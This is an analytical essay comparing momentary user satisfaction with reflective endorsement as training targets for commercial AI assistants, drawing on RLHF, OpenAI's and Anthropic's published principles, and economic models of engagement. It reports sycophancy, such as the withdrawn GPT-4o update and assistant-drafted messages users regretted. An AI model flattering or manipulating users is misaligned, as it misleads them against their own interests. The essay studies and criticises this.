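# Momentary user satisfaction and reflective endorsement as targets for commercial AI

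## What the two targets are and how an assistant is tuned toward them

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and does tasks for people in ordinary language. A company makes one by training a language model on a very large amount of text and then tuning it to respond the way the company wants. People's reactions to responses guide much of this tuning, and those reactions can change. A person may like a response when they read it and think worse of it after acting on it, or the reverse. A company can tune its assistant toward approval at the moment of reading, or toward help that people would still endorse after seeing the results and thinking them over.

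Suppose a user writes an angry message to a former partner late at night and asks an assistant whether to send it. The assistant could flatter the user by calling the message honest and brave, agreeing that the former partner needs to hear it, and offering a version with sharper wording. Or it could ask what the user hopes will happen once the former partner reads it, ask whether the user knows or only suspects that the accusation in the third line is true, and suggest rereading the message in the morning.

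If the company asks for a rating at once, the flattering reply will probably get the higher one, because people like assistants that agree with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that users found an assistant more competent and trustworthy, and were more satisfied with it, when it shared their opinions. By the next day, the user who got the flattering reply may have sent the message and received an angry reply or been blocked. The company still has the thumbs-up on record, though the user might now want to take it back. The user who got the questions may feel relieved, or may still resent the second-guessing. A month later, the anger has gone and the consequences are clearer, such as whether the two can still agree on who keeps the flat. The user can now judge the advice by things that mattered all along, but may still not favour the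 questioning reply. Some angry messages end a bad relationship for good, and a user who held one back may come to see the questions as timid advice.

Some users in real conversations have regretted acting on an assistant's help. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. The team came mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the University of Toronto. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare in the data, but the method could only find users who went back to the same conversation and said what had happened.

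### Four quantities

The case already involves more than two things that a company might want to raise. Four of them need separate names.

| Quantity | Meaning | How a company can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | A user's approval of a response or conversation at the time | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a rating, a choice between two answers |
| Engagement | How much people use the product | Time spent, messages sent, sessions opened |
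| Retention | Whether users come back or keep paying over days, weeks or months | Return visits, subscription renewals |
| Reflective endorsement | The judgment a user would make of the same help after learning its consequences and considering it against their own goals | No direct record; later questions to users give an estimate |

These four often rise together, which makes them easy to mistake for measures of a single thing, a "good product", but each can change without the others. Someone can return every day to something they regret. Television is the standard example. In *What are you optimizing for?*, a paper on recommender systems (the software that chooses what a feed or video site shows next), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note that many people report watching more television than they endorse on looking back. Conversely, a tenant who asks what a clause in a lease means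 may get a clear answer, leave satisfied and have no reason to come back. Engagement and retention are then close to zero, even though the help was as good as it could be.

Engagement can even rise because the help was bad. A user who sends five more messages to correct a mistake raises the message count. The user whose angry message went wrong may open the assistant the next morning to ask how to repair the damage, and the extra session will be counted as a success. Retention is somewhat closer to a considered judgment, since a person who pays each month has had time to see results. But people also keep subscriptions out of habit, because an employer pays, or because moving their files and history elsewhere is a nuisance.

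Only the first three leave a direct record, so companies tend to use them as proxies, or measurable stand-ins for something they cannot measure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a common trade-off in which the easier a proxy is to collect, the less closely it may relate to what it stands for. Its example is income, which is simple to record but often a poor guide to how satisfied people are with their lives.

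### The idea of reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is what a person would want if they were informed, calm and reasoning from their own values. Being informed corrects false beliefs, for instance about how the former partner will react. Being calm keeps a passing mood from distorting their judgment. The third condition makes the user's own values the standard, rather than those of the assistant's maker. If a user would still prefer bluntness to peace on full reflection, an assistant that steers them toward peace has failed by this measure, even if its maker thinks the advice is wise.

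A choice that someone would endorse on reflection may be very unpleasant at the time. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a man trapped by a boulder who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He does not want to do it, but if he could step back and reflect, he would want himself to.

The usual vocabulary comes from two philosophers. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) separated first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The user who longs to send the message and also wishes to be free of that longing has one of each. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagined a person, A, and an ideal adviser, A+, who is A with complete knowledge of their own psychology, circumstances and history, and with no defect in reasoning from ends to means. Railton asks what A+ would want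 A to want, given A's actual situation. A+'s wishes for themselves would be a bad guide because A+ has nothing to find out, while A may badly need to ask a question before acting. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), which reproduces the passage, presents its wording as an attempt to avoid this kind of mistake. Others, including Zhuang (2025) in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reject the account itself.

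Psychology suggests that the two judgments will sometimes differ. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people hold preferences in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments about who they are, and general values. These layers coexist and can conflict. People also give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so they plan to wait for the better option while both options are far off, then switch to the quick one when it is close. A rating given at the moment of reading is made when immediate wants are strongest.

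The same review shows why a later rating is also an imperfect measure. After people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A month after sending the message, a user may defend it partly because they sent it.

No company can consult A+, but it can ask real users under better conditions. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their use over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it fits their goals. Versions of this exist in the technology industry as "the regret test". *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users one question at the time of use and another after the consequences have become visible. The answers are still estimates, because they come from people who know more than they did but are far from knowing everything.

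### How user signals reach a product

Tuning begins after the basic training on text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes ChatGPT. (Sycophancy here means agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given to please the user.) The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. No user has rated anything yet, and the target is whatever the examples were meant to show.

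In response comparisons, a rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then picks the best one. The rater is often a paid worker rather than the person with the problem, so this signal tracks an onlooker's momentary satisfaction. In the case of the angry message, the onlooker is calmer than the user and might well prefer the questioning reply. The onlooker also knows little about the user's values and will never learn what happened. Gabriel and colleagues add that raters' preferences can end up determining how a model treats people quite unlike them, and that averaging over raters favours those in the majority.

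**The preference model.** Comparisons are slow and costly to collect, so the company trains a second model to predict them. This preference model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater would choose one response over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

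Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. The comparisons determine what the score measures. If raters chose on first reading, a high score means that a response is likely to win on first reading, and the formula cannot add information the raters lacked.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** The assistant now writes responses to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF reinforces whatever the preference model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Sharma and colleagues observe that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may not serve users' long-term interests. The preference model's score is seldom the only reward. OpenAI lists several considerations: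 whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, and in line with its Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Only the last is plainly momentary satisfaction. Rewarding correctness will often serve reflective endorsement, since few people endorse a falsehood once they discover it. When the two targets conflict, the weights the company gives the rewards determine which target prevails.

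**Written principles and model-generated data.** Companies no longer tune assistants only with RLHF in its original form. According to Sharma and colleagues, they often also train on synthetic data, text that models generate from a written specification or "constitution", while human feedback keeps a central role. In a related method, a model replaces the human rater and judges responses against written rules. Both methods train the assistant toward what the document says. If the document says the assistant should serve users' long-term interests, the company is to that extent aiming directly at reflective endorsement. It then relies on the model that generates or judges the examples to determine what a given user would endorse, usually without any information about how things turned out.

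Some users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can use these ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy. The company considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Thumbs data mostly track the actual user's momentary satisfaction. However, in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, conversations in which users had acted against their own values got fewer thumbs-up than average, which the researchers attributed to the regret expressed in many of them. A rating can therefore reflect hindsight if the user returns to the conversation to report what happened, but most users have no reason to do so.

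When a new version looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. The test is reliable for what it measures because the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they received. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The test therefore tracks momentary satisfaction and engagement, and also retention if it runs long enough. It could track reflective endorsement if the company asked both groups for their judgment weeks later, but that takes time, and the company wants to release the new version.

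The company then decides whether to release the version. At OpenAI, decision-makers have the A/B test results, scores on prepared test questions, safety checks, and the impressions of experienced staff who have spent time talking with the model. These impressions can reflect a considered view of what is good for users and reveal problems that don't show up in the test results, but they are hard to defend when those results are favourable. Whether the release favours momentary satisfaction or reflective endorsement depends on which evidence the company allows to block it.

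### Where the targets agree and where they part

For a large share of requests, the choice between targets hardly matters. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and a user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the correct figure and would want the same one next month. In such cases the user often sees the consequences before rating the response, so the immediate rating already reflects much of what a later one would. This agreement depends on how well the user checks the response, because code can run without errors and still contain a security flaw that surfaces months later.

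The two targets diverge when results arrive late or when the user wants to hear a particular answer. Personal advice has both features, as does feedback on the user's own work. A novelist, for example, may enjoy praise for a manuscript that twenty agents later reject. A student who asks for the solution to an exercise is usually happier to get it than to get a hint, but doesn't find out until the exam which would have helped more.

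The Claude conversations give a rough idea of how much use falls on each side. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of all the conversations. A model rated the transcripts, and a user would not necessarily later reject a conversation with such potential, so the figures are a better guide to where the targets might diverge than to how often they do.

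Early enthusiasm can also fade without turning into regret. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports an experiment in which people set goals with a chatbot, with a written questionnaire or with no support. At first, chatbot users were more willing to recommend their experience than questionnaire users, by about half a standard deviation. At the later measurement, that difference was no longer statistically significant, although the chatbot still did better than no support. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have overestimated how much its users preferred the chatbot to the questionnaire.

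Developers can aim at reflective endorsement only if considered judgments differ from immediate ones in some stable way, a company can collect or predict them at a reasonable cost, and training on them produces an assistant whose help people do endorse later. These conditions are technical and psychological, but whether developers choose to pursue the target depends on money and competition. Gabriel and colleagues warn that commercial incentives can favour products that people like and use over products that promote their long-term wellbeing, and they point out that an assistant could treat its users well and still fail as a business. A company might have an excellent measure of what users endorse and ignore it when deciding what to launch because the other version sells better. It might also sincerely want to serve users' considered interests but have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings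 to guide it.

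## What developers say they optimize for

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing what they want their assistants to do for users, and both companies say that holding people's attention is not the aim. The documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, or at least of what they will say in public, but weaker evidence of how training goes and which versions they release. Useful questions about each document are what the company rules out, what it still counts as success, and whether an outsider could check. The documents don't bind Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, which offer competing assistants.

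### OpenAI's August 2025 post

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) about three months after withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In it, the company rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. It said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. For example, ChatGPT Agent can carry out tasks such as booking a doctor's appointment while the user is not in the app.

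OpenAI turns away from engagement here but keeps retention. It pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also expects that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and keep subscribing, so it concludes that its goals align with theirs. The phrase "care more" also leaves room for a company to put finished tasks first and still look at time spent when it compares two versions.

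OpenAI also said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, beyond whether a user liked the answer in the moment. This is the closest the post comes to reflective endorsement. However, the company did not define the measure, report any results or say when it would publish them. It might ask users weeks later, have a model judge their conversations, or infer usefulness from what they do next. If it infers usefulness from whether they come back, it is measuring retention.

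Among the more visible changes in the post, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also planned a new approach to personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with them rather than give an answer. Under this approach, the questioning reply to the angry message would be the better one. The approach is based on OpenAI's view of good help, and some users would still prefer a straight opinion after thinking it over.

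OpenAI's own test has a similar weakness. Staff are meant to ask whether they would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. This rules out much flattery, but it relies on the judgment of a caring onlooker instead of the user. An assistant that reassures a parent may seem patronizing to their adult child, and reflective endorsement depends on what the child thinks.

Later product decisions point in both directions. OpenAI reports in its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes, that in March 2026 it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in one model's responses. Such phrases invite another message whether or not the user needs one, so reducing them fits the August post and may well have lowered engagement. In January, OpenAI had shortened the time another model spends reasoning before it answers, because it had observed that users prefer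 faster responses. Users notice a wait immediately but may notice a slightly worse answer much later or never. OpenAI says it runs experiments to balance speed against quality, and plenty of people would endorse a quick answer to a simple question. Still, the reason it gave for the January change was a preference users show in the moment.

### The Model Spec

The August post is a page or two addressed to users. The Model Spec is much longer and more exact. OpenAI gives each rule in it a level of authority, which determines who can set the rule aside. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Users and outside developers who build products on the model can set aside a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. The model can set aside a guideline without an explicit instruction if the context suggests the user wants something else.

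The version OpenAI (2025) published in October has four rules relevant to the choice between the two targets. In the last rule, "misalignments" means mismatches between a conversation and the user's goals.

| Rule | Level | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| No other objectives | Root | Pursue no goals beyond its instructions, such as revenue for OpenAI |
| Respect real-world ties | Root | Avoid language or behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance |
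| Don't be sycophantic | User | Keep the facts the same whatever the user's opinion, and give constructive feedback |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Guideline | Briefly mention a conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision |

The guideline on misalignments comes closest to reflective endorsement, but it has the least authority. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many rules as possible at this level to give users control and avoid paternalism. This is a serious reason, because a user who has heard the concern and still wants to send the message is entitled to send it. But context can override a guideline, and an angry user's insistence is part of the context, so the warning may be easiest to override when the user is most likely to regret ignoring it.

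The assistant should also assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. This guess about people in general will often be right, but someone who wants an invoice formatted by five o'clock may not want to learn how to do it.

Under the rule on sycophancy, the content of a factual answer should not change with the opinion the user attaches to the question. Outsiders can check this by asking the same question twice, with opposite opinions, and comparing the answers. Feedback on a user's work is harder to check, because fair-minded readers could disagree about whether a given reply contains enough criticism. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a haiku on eating fast food in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule because it never mentions that the lines depart from the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The acceptable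 reply also praises the poem, but it mentions the departure in passing and calls it perfectly fine.

A related honesty rule forbids even white lies. For example, when a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the assistant may not say it is sure she will. That answer would probably get a better rating right away, so OpenAI is giving up some momentary satisfaction.

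OpenAI illustrates its rule against other objectives with a user on the free plan who is short of money and curious about upgrading. The assistant should compare the plans and add that the free one may be enough. The October text lists revenue and upselling among the forbidden goals and does not mention time on site. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI posted in March, describes the same rule as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The release notes record one revision between those dates, in December 2025, and describe it as new principles for teenagers plus minor edits. Either one of those edits added time on site to the list, or OpenAI reads the general ban as covering it.

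The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI free to seek more time on site when that time benefits the user. This is sensible in principle, since a student can benefit from spending an extra hour understanding a proof. But time on site doesn't show whether the user benefited, so the strength of the commitment depends on how OpenAI measures benefit.

A company can also select for something its assistant does not pursue. Suppose it trains five versions, none of which ever tries to prolong a conversation, and releases the one whose users come back most often. The company has selected for return visits even though every version obeyed the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that this commitment covers its intentions in training as well as directly measurable behaviour, so testing the finished model cannot settle whether OpenAI has kept it. The Model Spec also covers only the model, so features OpenAI builds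 around it, such as memory, need their own rules.

OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's notes, the changes include clearer guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers and respond to questions based on a false premise. The second change is relevant to sycophancy, because accepting a false premise is one way of agreeing with a user against the facts.

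### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic uses the idea of reflective endorsement almost by name. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. It says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so depending on Claude for it is fine. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This wording was still in place in June 2026.

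The passage applies the test only to reliance. For help in general, Anthropic asks Claude to decide how much weight to give what the user wants right now, the goal behind the request, standards the user has not spelled out, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing. To serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. By that standard, Claude should avoid flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation, moralizing and paternalism. This is a reasonable fallback when Claude knows little about a user, but common wisdom is a different standard from that user's own values.

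Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they get real value and not out of compulsion. It also wants Claude to avoid fostering "excessive" engagement if it isn't in the person's genuine interest. These qualifiers have the same difficulty as OpenAI's "non-beneficial", since somebody has to decide what is excessive and what is in a person's genuine interest.

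Anthropic expresses both targets in a single sentence, which says it hopes people will leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off and will generally feel that Claude has had a positive impact on their lives. The user who received the flattering reply about the angry message might well leave feeling better off, but by the next day he would be less likely to say that Claude had improved his life. A company could check the first outcome by asking users at the end of a conversation, but it would need to wait before checking the second.

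In a post introducing the constitution, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the text to construct training data, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. The company can then train later models on this data, so the phrase about reflection, unlike a statement to the press, can affect which responses a future Claude gives. The model that ranks the responses still has to estimate what a person would endorse, and Anthropic tells readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and its models' behavior.

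### Advertising and the dispute over return visits

The companies differ most clearly on how to interpret a return visit. Anthropic's position comes from *Claude is a space to think*, its February 2026 explanation of why it keeps advertising out of Claude. One reason it gives is that conversations with an assistant are open-ended and often deeply personal, so ads would feel out of place in many of them. Another is that ads could work against helpfulness. The company gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The user may be unable to tell which motive produced a recommendation.

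Ads that appear beside the conversation without affecting the responses would avoid that problem. Anthropic objects to them because they would create an incentive to increase how long and how often people use Claude. It argues that neither measure is necessarily aligned with real helpfulness, since the most useful conversation may be short or may settle the matter without prompting more. It adds that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it. It also says that researchers do not yet understand well how the goals a company sets turn into a model's behaviour, so the effects of an advertising incentive would be hard to predict.

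OpenAI, which has since put ads in ChatGPT, treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. It argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will come back and subscribe. But return visits are evidence that ChatGPT helped people only if those who got bad help tend to stay away.

How strongly a return visit indicates good help depends on how often badly served users come back. In a hypothetical example, an assistant serves half of its users well, and 60 percent of them return within a week. If only 10 percent of the badly served users return, the chance that a returning user got good help is about 86 percent. If 50 percent of them return, the chance is about 55 percent, barely above the 50 percent for all users. The company can't tell which case applies from the number of returns alone.

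How often badly served users return will depend on what they wanted help with. A programmer whose code keeps crashing knows the help was bad and can try another assistant. A novelist whose manuscript was overpraised may keep using the same assistant for months and may blame the agents for the rejections. Return visits are therefore most informative for tasks where immediate ratings already work well, and least informative for personal advice and feedback on the user's own work, where momentary satisfaction and reflective endorsement are most likely to differ.

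OpenAI's reason still has some merit, because a user who returns after a month has seen more of the results than one who rates a response immediately. If returns fall sharply after a new release, the company should look for problems that thumbs-up ratings didn't reveal. Monthly returns are better evidence than daily ones, which can reflect little more than habit. But a rise in returns alone does not show that users would endorse the help, and OpenAI claims more than its evidence supports when it concludes that its goals align with users' goals.

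Anthropic's point that the best conversation may be a short one is a good argument against counting minutes or messages, but a weaker one against counting return visits. A user who gets a quick, complete answer may come back with a different problem because the first conversation went well. The stronger argument against counting return visits is that the count doesn't show whether people return because they gain something or out of compulsion, a distinction Anthropic draws in its constitution.

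The two companies' practices may also differ less than their statements do. Anthropic objects to an incentive to optimize for frequent return visits, whereas OpenAI says that it pays attention to them. A company can track return visits without using them to choose which version to release. The figure is more informative if the company doesn't select for it, because selection favors any trick that brings people back as well as better help. OpenAI does not say in its August post whether return visits can decide which version it releases, and Anthropic does not say in its post whether it tracks them.

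Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions rather than ads, and says Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer. But subscribers who stop using a service are likely to cancel it, so the company still has a reason to want people back next month, even if it has less reason than an ad-funded company to want long conversations. Companies would learn more by asking returning users whether the earlier help had worked out than from the visit itself.

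Refusing ads means giving up revenue, so it is better evidence of intent than a general statement of care. A company that sells mainly to businesses and subscribers gives up less than one that must pay for a very large number of free users. Anthropic has also left open the possibility of revisiting its no-ads policy, and has promised to explain its reasons if it does.

### What outsiders can check

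Users can easily see whether Claude shows sponsored links beside a conversation, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a commercial aim has shaped the response itself. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects to ads in ChatGPT on these grounds, arguing that without access to training data or tuning methods, users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product. The same is true of adjustments that favour engagement, since a reply that ends with an offer of further help might come from a company that wants another message or from one that wants to complete the user's task.

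*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says it tried to cover as many of the document's claims as possible with a small number of scenarios. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but cautions that a small part of this comes from judging old models by newer rules. Such tests can detect when a model praises a bad haiku or pushes an upgrade on someone who doesn't need it. But because they score responses to prepared scenarios, they cannot show whether a real user was glad of the advice a month later.

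When a model breaks a rule, outsiders may also struggle to tell what the failure means. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, miss unusual situations, or carry over to new situations in unintended ways. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so delay is a poor explanation for a failure that continues a year after OpenAI wrote the rule. But OpenAI also says it may resolve a mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the document. A later model could therefore comply because OpenAI had relaxed the rule, and a reader would have to compare versions of the text to notice.

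Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users could see that ChatGPT had become too agreeable, but they did not know how the balance of rewards had changed until OpenAI described it, and a published rule against flattery would not have told them.

Public documents do have some practical force. OpenAI says the Model Spec gives its research, product, safety and legal staff a shared vocabulary and a way to propose changes, so an employee who objects to a release can cite a rule the company has already approved. Users and critics can cite the same rules. If an assistant urges a struggling user to upgrade, they can point to the published promise it broke, and OpenAI cannot easily dismiss their complaint as a matter of taste.

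OpenAI's promise to measure long-term usefulness is harder to enforce. The company neither defines such a measure nor reports any results from one in its August 2025 post or its March 2026 account of the Model Spec. Outsiders could judge the measure only if OpenAI published the question it asks users, how long after the conversation it asks, how many people answer, and the results for each version it considered releasing. An auditor would also need access to the release decisions to see whether OpenAI had ever rejected a version with high ratings but poor long-term results.

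## What economic models predict about sellers' choices

Economists can study release decisions without seeing inside a company. They assume the company chooses whatever earns it the most money, then work out which choice that is. The predicted choice depends on how well users know themselves and on what the company gets paid for.

OpenAI's claim that its goals align with its users' goals is a version of an older optimistic argument about markets. It assumes that users learn over time which help serves them, that they can leave an assistant that serves them badly, and that the company's revenue depends on their staying. If all three premises are true, even a company that cares only about money will offer help that users endorse, because flattery will drive customers away. Each of the models below weakens at least one of these premises.

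### When better help earns more

Suppose a company tries two versions of an assistant on separate groups of 100 users. Version A pleases people at once. Ten of the 100 subscribe at $20 a month, and 5 percent of subscribers leave each month. Version B asks more awkward questions, so only 8.5 of every 100 users subscribe, averaged over many groups, but it serves them better and 4 percent leave each month. The example assumes that A serves people worse, but a pleasing assistant need not do harm. In the 2026 study *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for instance, a sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less polarized on average.

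If the same share of subscribers leaves every month, the average subscriber stays for one month divided by that share, which is 20 months for A and 25 for B. The revenue from each group is then:

A: 10 subscribers × $20 × 20 months = $4,000

B: 8.5 subscribers × $20 × 25 months = $4,250

B comes out ahead, consistent with the optimistic argument, but only by about 6 percent. Its lead disappears if its monthly loss of subscribers rises above 4.25 percent, an increase of one departure per month for every 400 subscribers.

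B's advantage also takes a long time to appear. A's group brings in more money in each of the first 16 months, and B's running total does not overtake A's until month 50. A six-week test would therefore favour A on both subscriptions and revenue. Even a company that knew the final totals might choose A if it needed money soon. A is worth more to any company that discounts future income by more than about 1.7 percent a month, or 22 percent a year.

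### Users who stay longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines the premise that users can leave. It models a feed of posts or videos run by a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how much they use the product.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the feed at all, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. In the model, the deliberate self's preferences count as what the user really wants. This is close to reflective endorsement, although the deliberate self chooses before the consequences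 are known.

Four quantities determine what happens. Each item is worth v on average to the deliberate self while that self is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the deliberate self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, a property the researchers call "moreishness", after the food one can't stop eating. For a user who opens the feed, the averages are:

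Welfare per session = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the deliberate self wants. The second term covers the rest of the session, when the user gains nothing and loses time worth W per item. Hooks therefore increase use but reduce welfare.

The table applies the formulas to some invented values, with W set at 1.

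| Change to the content | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| It hooks the impulsive self | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| It takes longer and gives less per item | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

All three changes lengthen the session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other two reduce it, but the company sees the same increase in use each time. More detailed records would not necessarily help, because the company still wouldn't know which of the user's selves had made the decisions.

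Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most-used content is worse for users than the best available content, there are only two possible reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second reason can apply even to a user with no impulsive self. An assistant could produce this effect by spreading one answer over five messages, because a user who still wants the answer has to keep going to get it. They also prove a result in favour of measuring use. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the most-used content will be close to the best for users.

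Being able to leave gives users only limited protection in this model. Suppose the company starts from the first row of the table and keeps making its content more moreish. Sessions grow to 15 items, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If the company goes any further, the user quits. The risk of losing users keeps the company from making a visit worse than no visit, but a company that maximizes use will have excellent usage figures until users leave, and it may push them to that limit.

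A company can get better evidence than session length alone by asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing their answers with the time they spent. It could also count visitors, since longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest moreish content. Or it could suggest breaks, because a user who leaves as soon as a break appears may have already wanted to stop. ChatGPT's break reminders could give OpenAI this kind of evidence.

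A conversation with an assistant differs from a feed because the user usually has to write the next message. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to users who choose each item from several options. They assume that having to choose interrupts the impulse, though previews of the options can revive it. A teaser at the end of an answer, or a suggested question the user can send with one tap, is much like a preview. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about these features than about an assistant that answers and stops.

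### Buyers who misjudge their own future use

The deliberate self in that model predicts its own lapses correctly. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, ask what a company should sell to people who don't predict theirs correctly. They distinguish goods that require effort now and bring benefits later, such as gym visits, from goods that bring pleasure now and costs later, such as credit card purchases. Buyers in their model give extra weight to the present, so they go to the gym less and borrow more than they planned.

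Suppose a gym charges a membership fee and a price per visit. A buyer who foresees her lapses wants visits to be cheap, because a low price will help her to go, and she will pay a higher membership fee in return. The gym earns most by charging her less per visit than the visit costs it to provide:

Price per visit = cost per visit − (1 − β) × later benefit

Here β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to future benefits when she decides whether to go. If a visit costs the gym $5 and brings her a later benefit worth $20, and β is 0.8, the best price is $1. The $4 discount exactly offsets her impatience, so she goes as often as she would have wanted in advance.

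A buyer who does not foresee her lapses also gets cheap visits, but because the gym can profit from her overestimate of how often she will go. Suppose she expects to go ten times a month and values each visit at $8. She will pay up to $80 a month for a membership with free visits. If she goes only four times, she gets $32 worth of visits, which cost the gym $20 to provide, and the gym makes a $60 profit. The company also gains from automatic renewal and fees that fall due later, because such buyers overestimate how promptly they will cancel.

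When a good brings pleasure first and drawbacks later, sellers do best to charge more per use than each use costs them. Buyers who foresee their lapses in self-control accept the higher price because it restrains them, while buyers who do not foresee them expect to pay it less often than they will. In both kinds of market, the price per use may be much the same whether the contract helps buyers control themselves or lets the seller profit from their mistakes.

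Some uses of an assistant resemble a gym membership. A man who subscribes to practise Spanish every evening makes an effort now for a skill he will have later. If he stops after a week but takes months to cancel, the company counts him as a retained subscriber. His case weakens the premise that users learn what serves them, since he misjudged how much he would practise when he subscribed. It also weakens the premise that users leave when a product doesn't serve them.

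Slow cancellation narrows B's lead in the earlier example. If every subscriber pays for three extra months after deciding to stop, A earns $4,600 and B earns $4,760. If the delay is longer than about eight months, A earns more. Every subscriber brings in the same amount over the extra months, so the delay helps the version with more sign-ups.

Competition may not correct such mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* models lenders who compete for borrowers with a taste for immediate gratification. Most types of borrower who misjudge themselves get cheap basic terms with large penalties for delay. They borrow too much and end up paying the penalties. A lender with no penalties would need higher basic charges, so its loan would look worse to people who expect to repay on time.

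Subscribers to an AI assistant have more chances to learn than mortgage borrowers do, because they pay a small amount every month and can see how little they have used the assistant. The mistake should shrink for those who look at the bill, though many people don't check a $20 charge on their card.

### Ads and the value of attention

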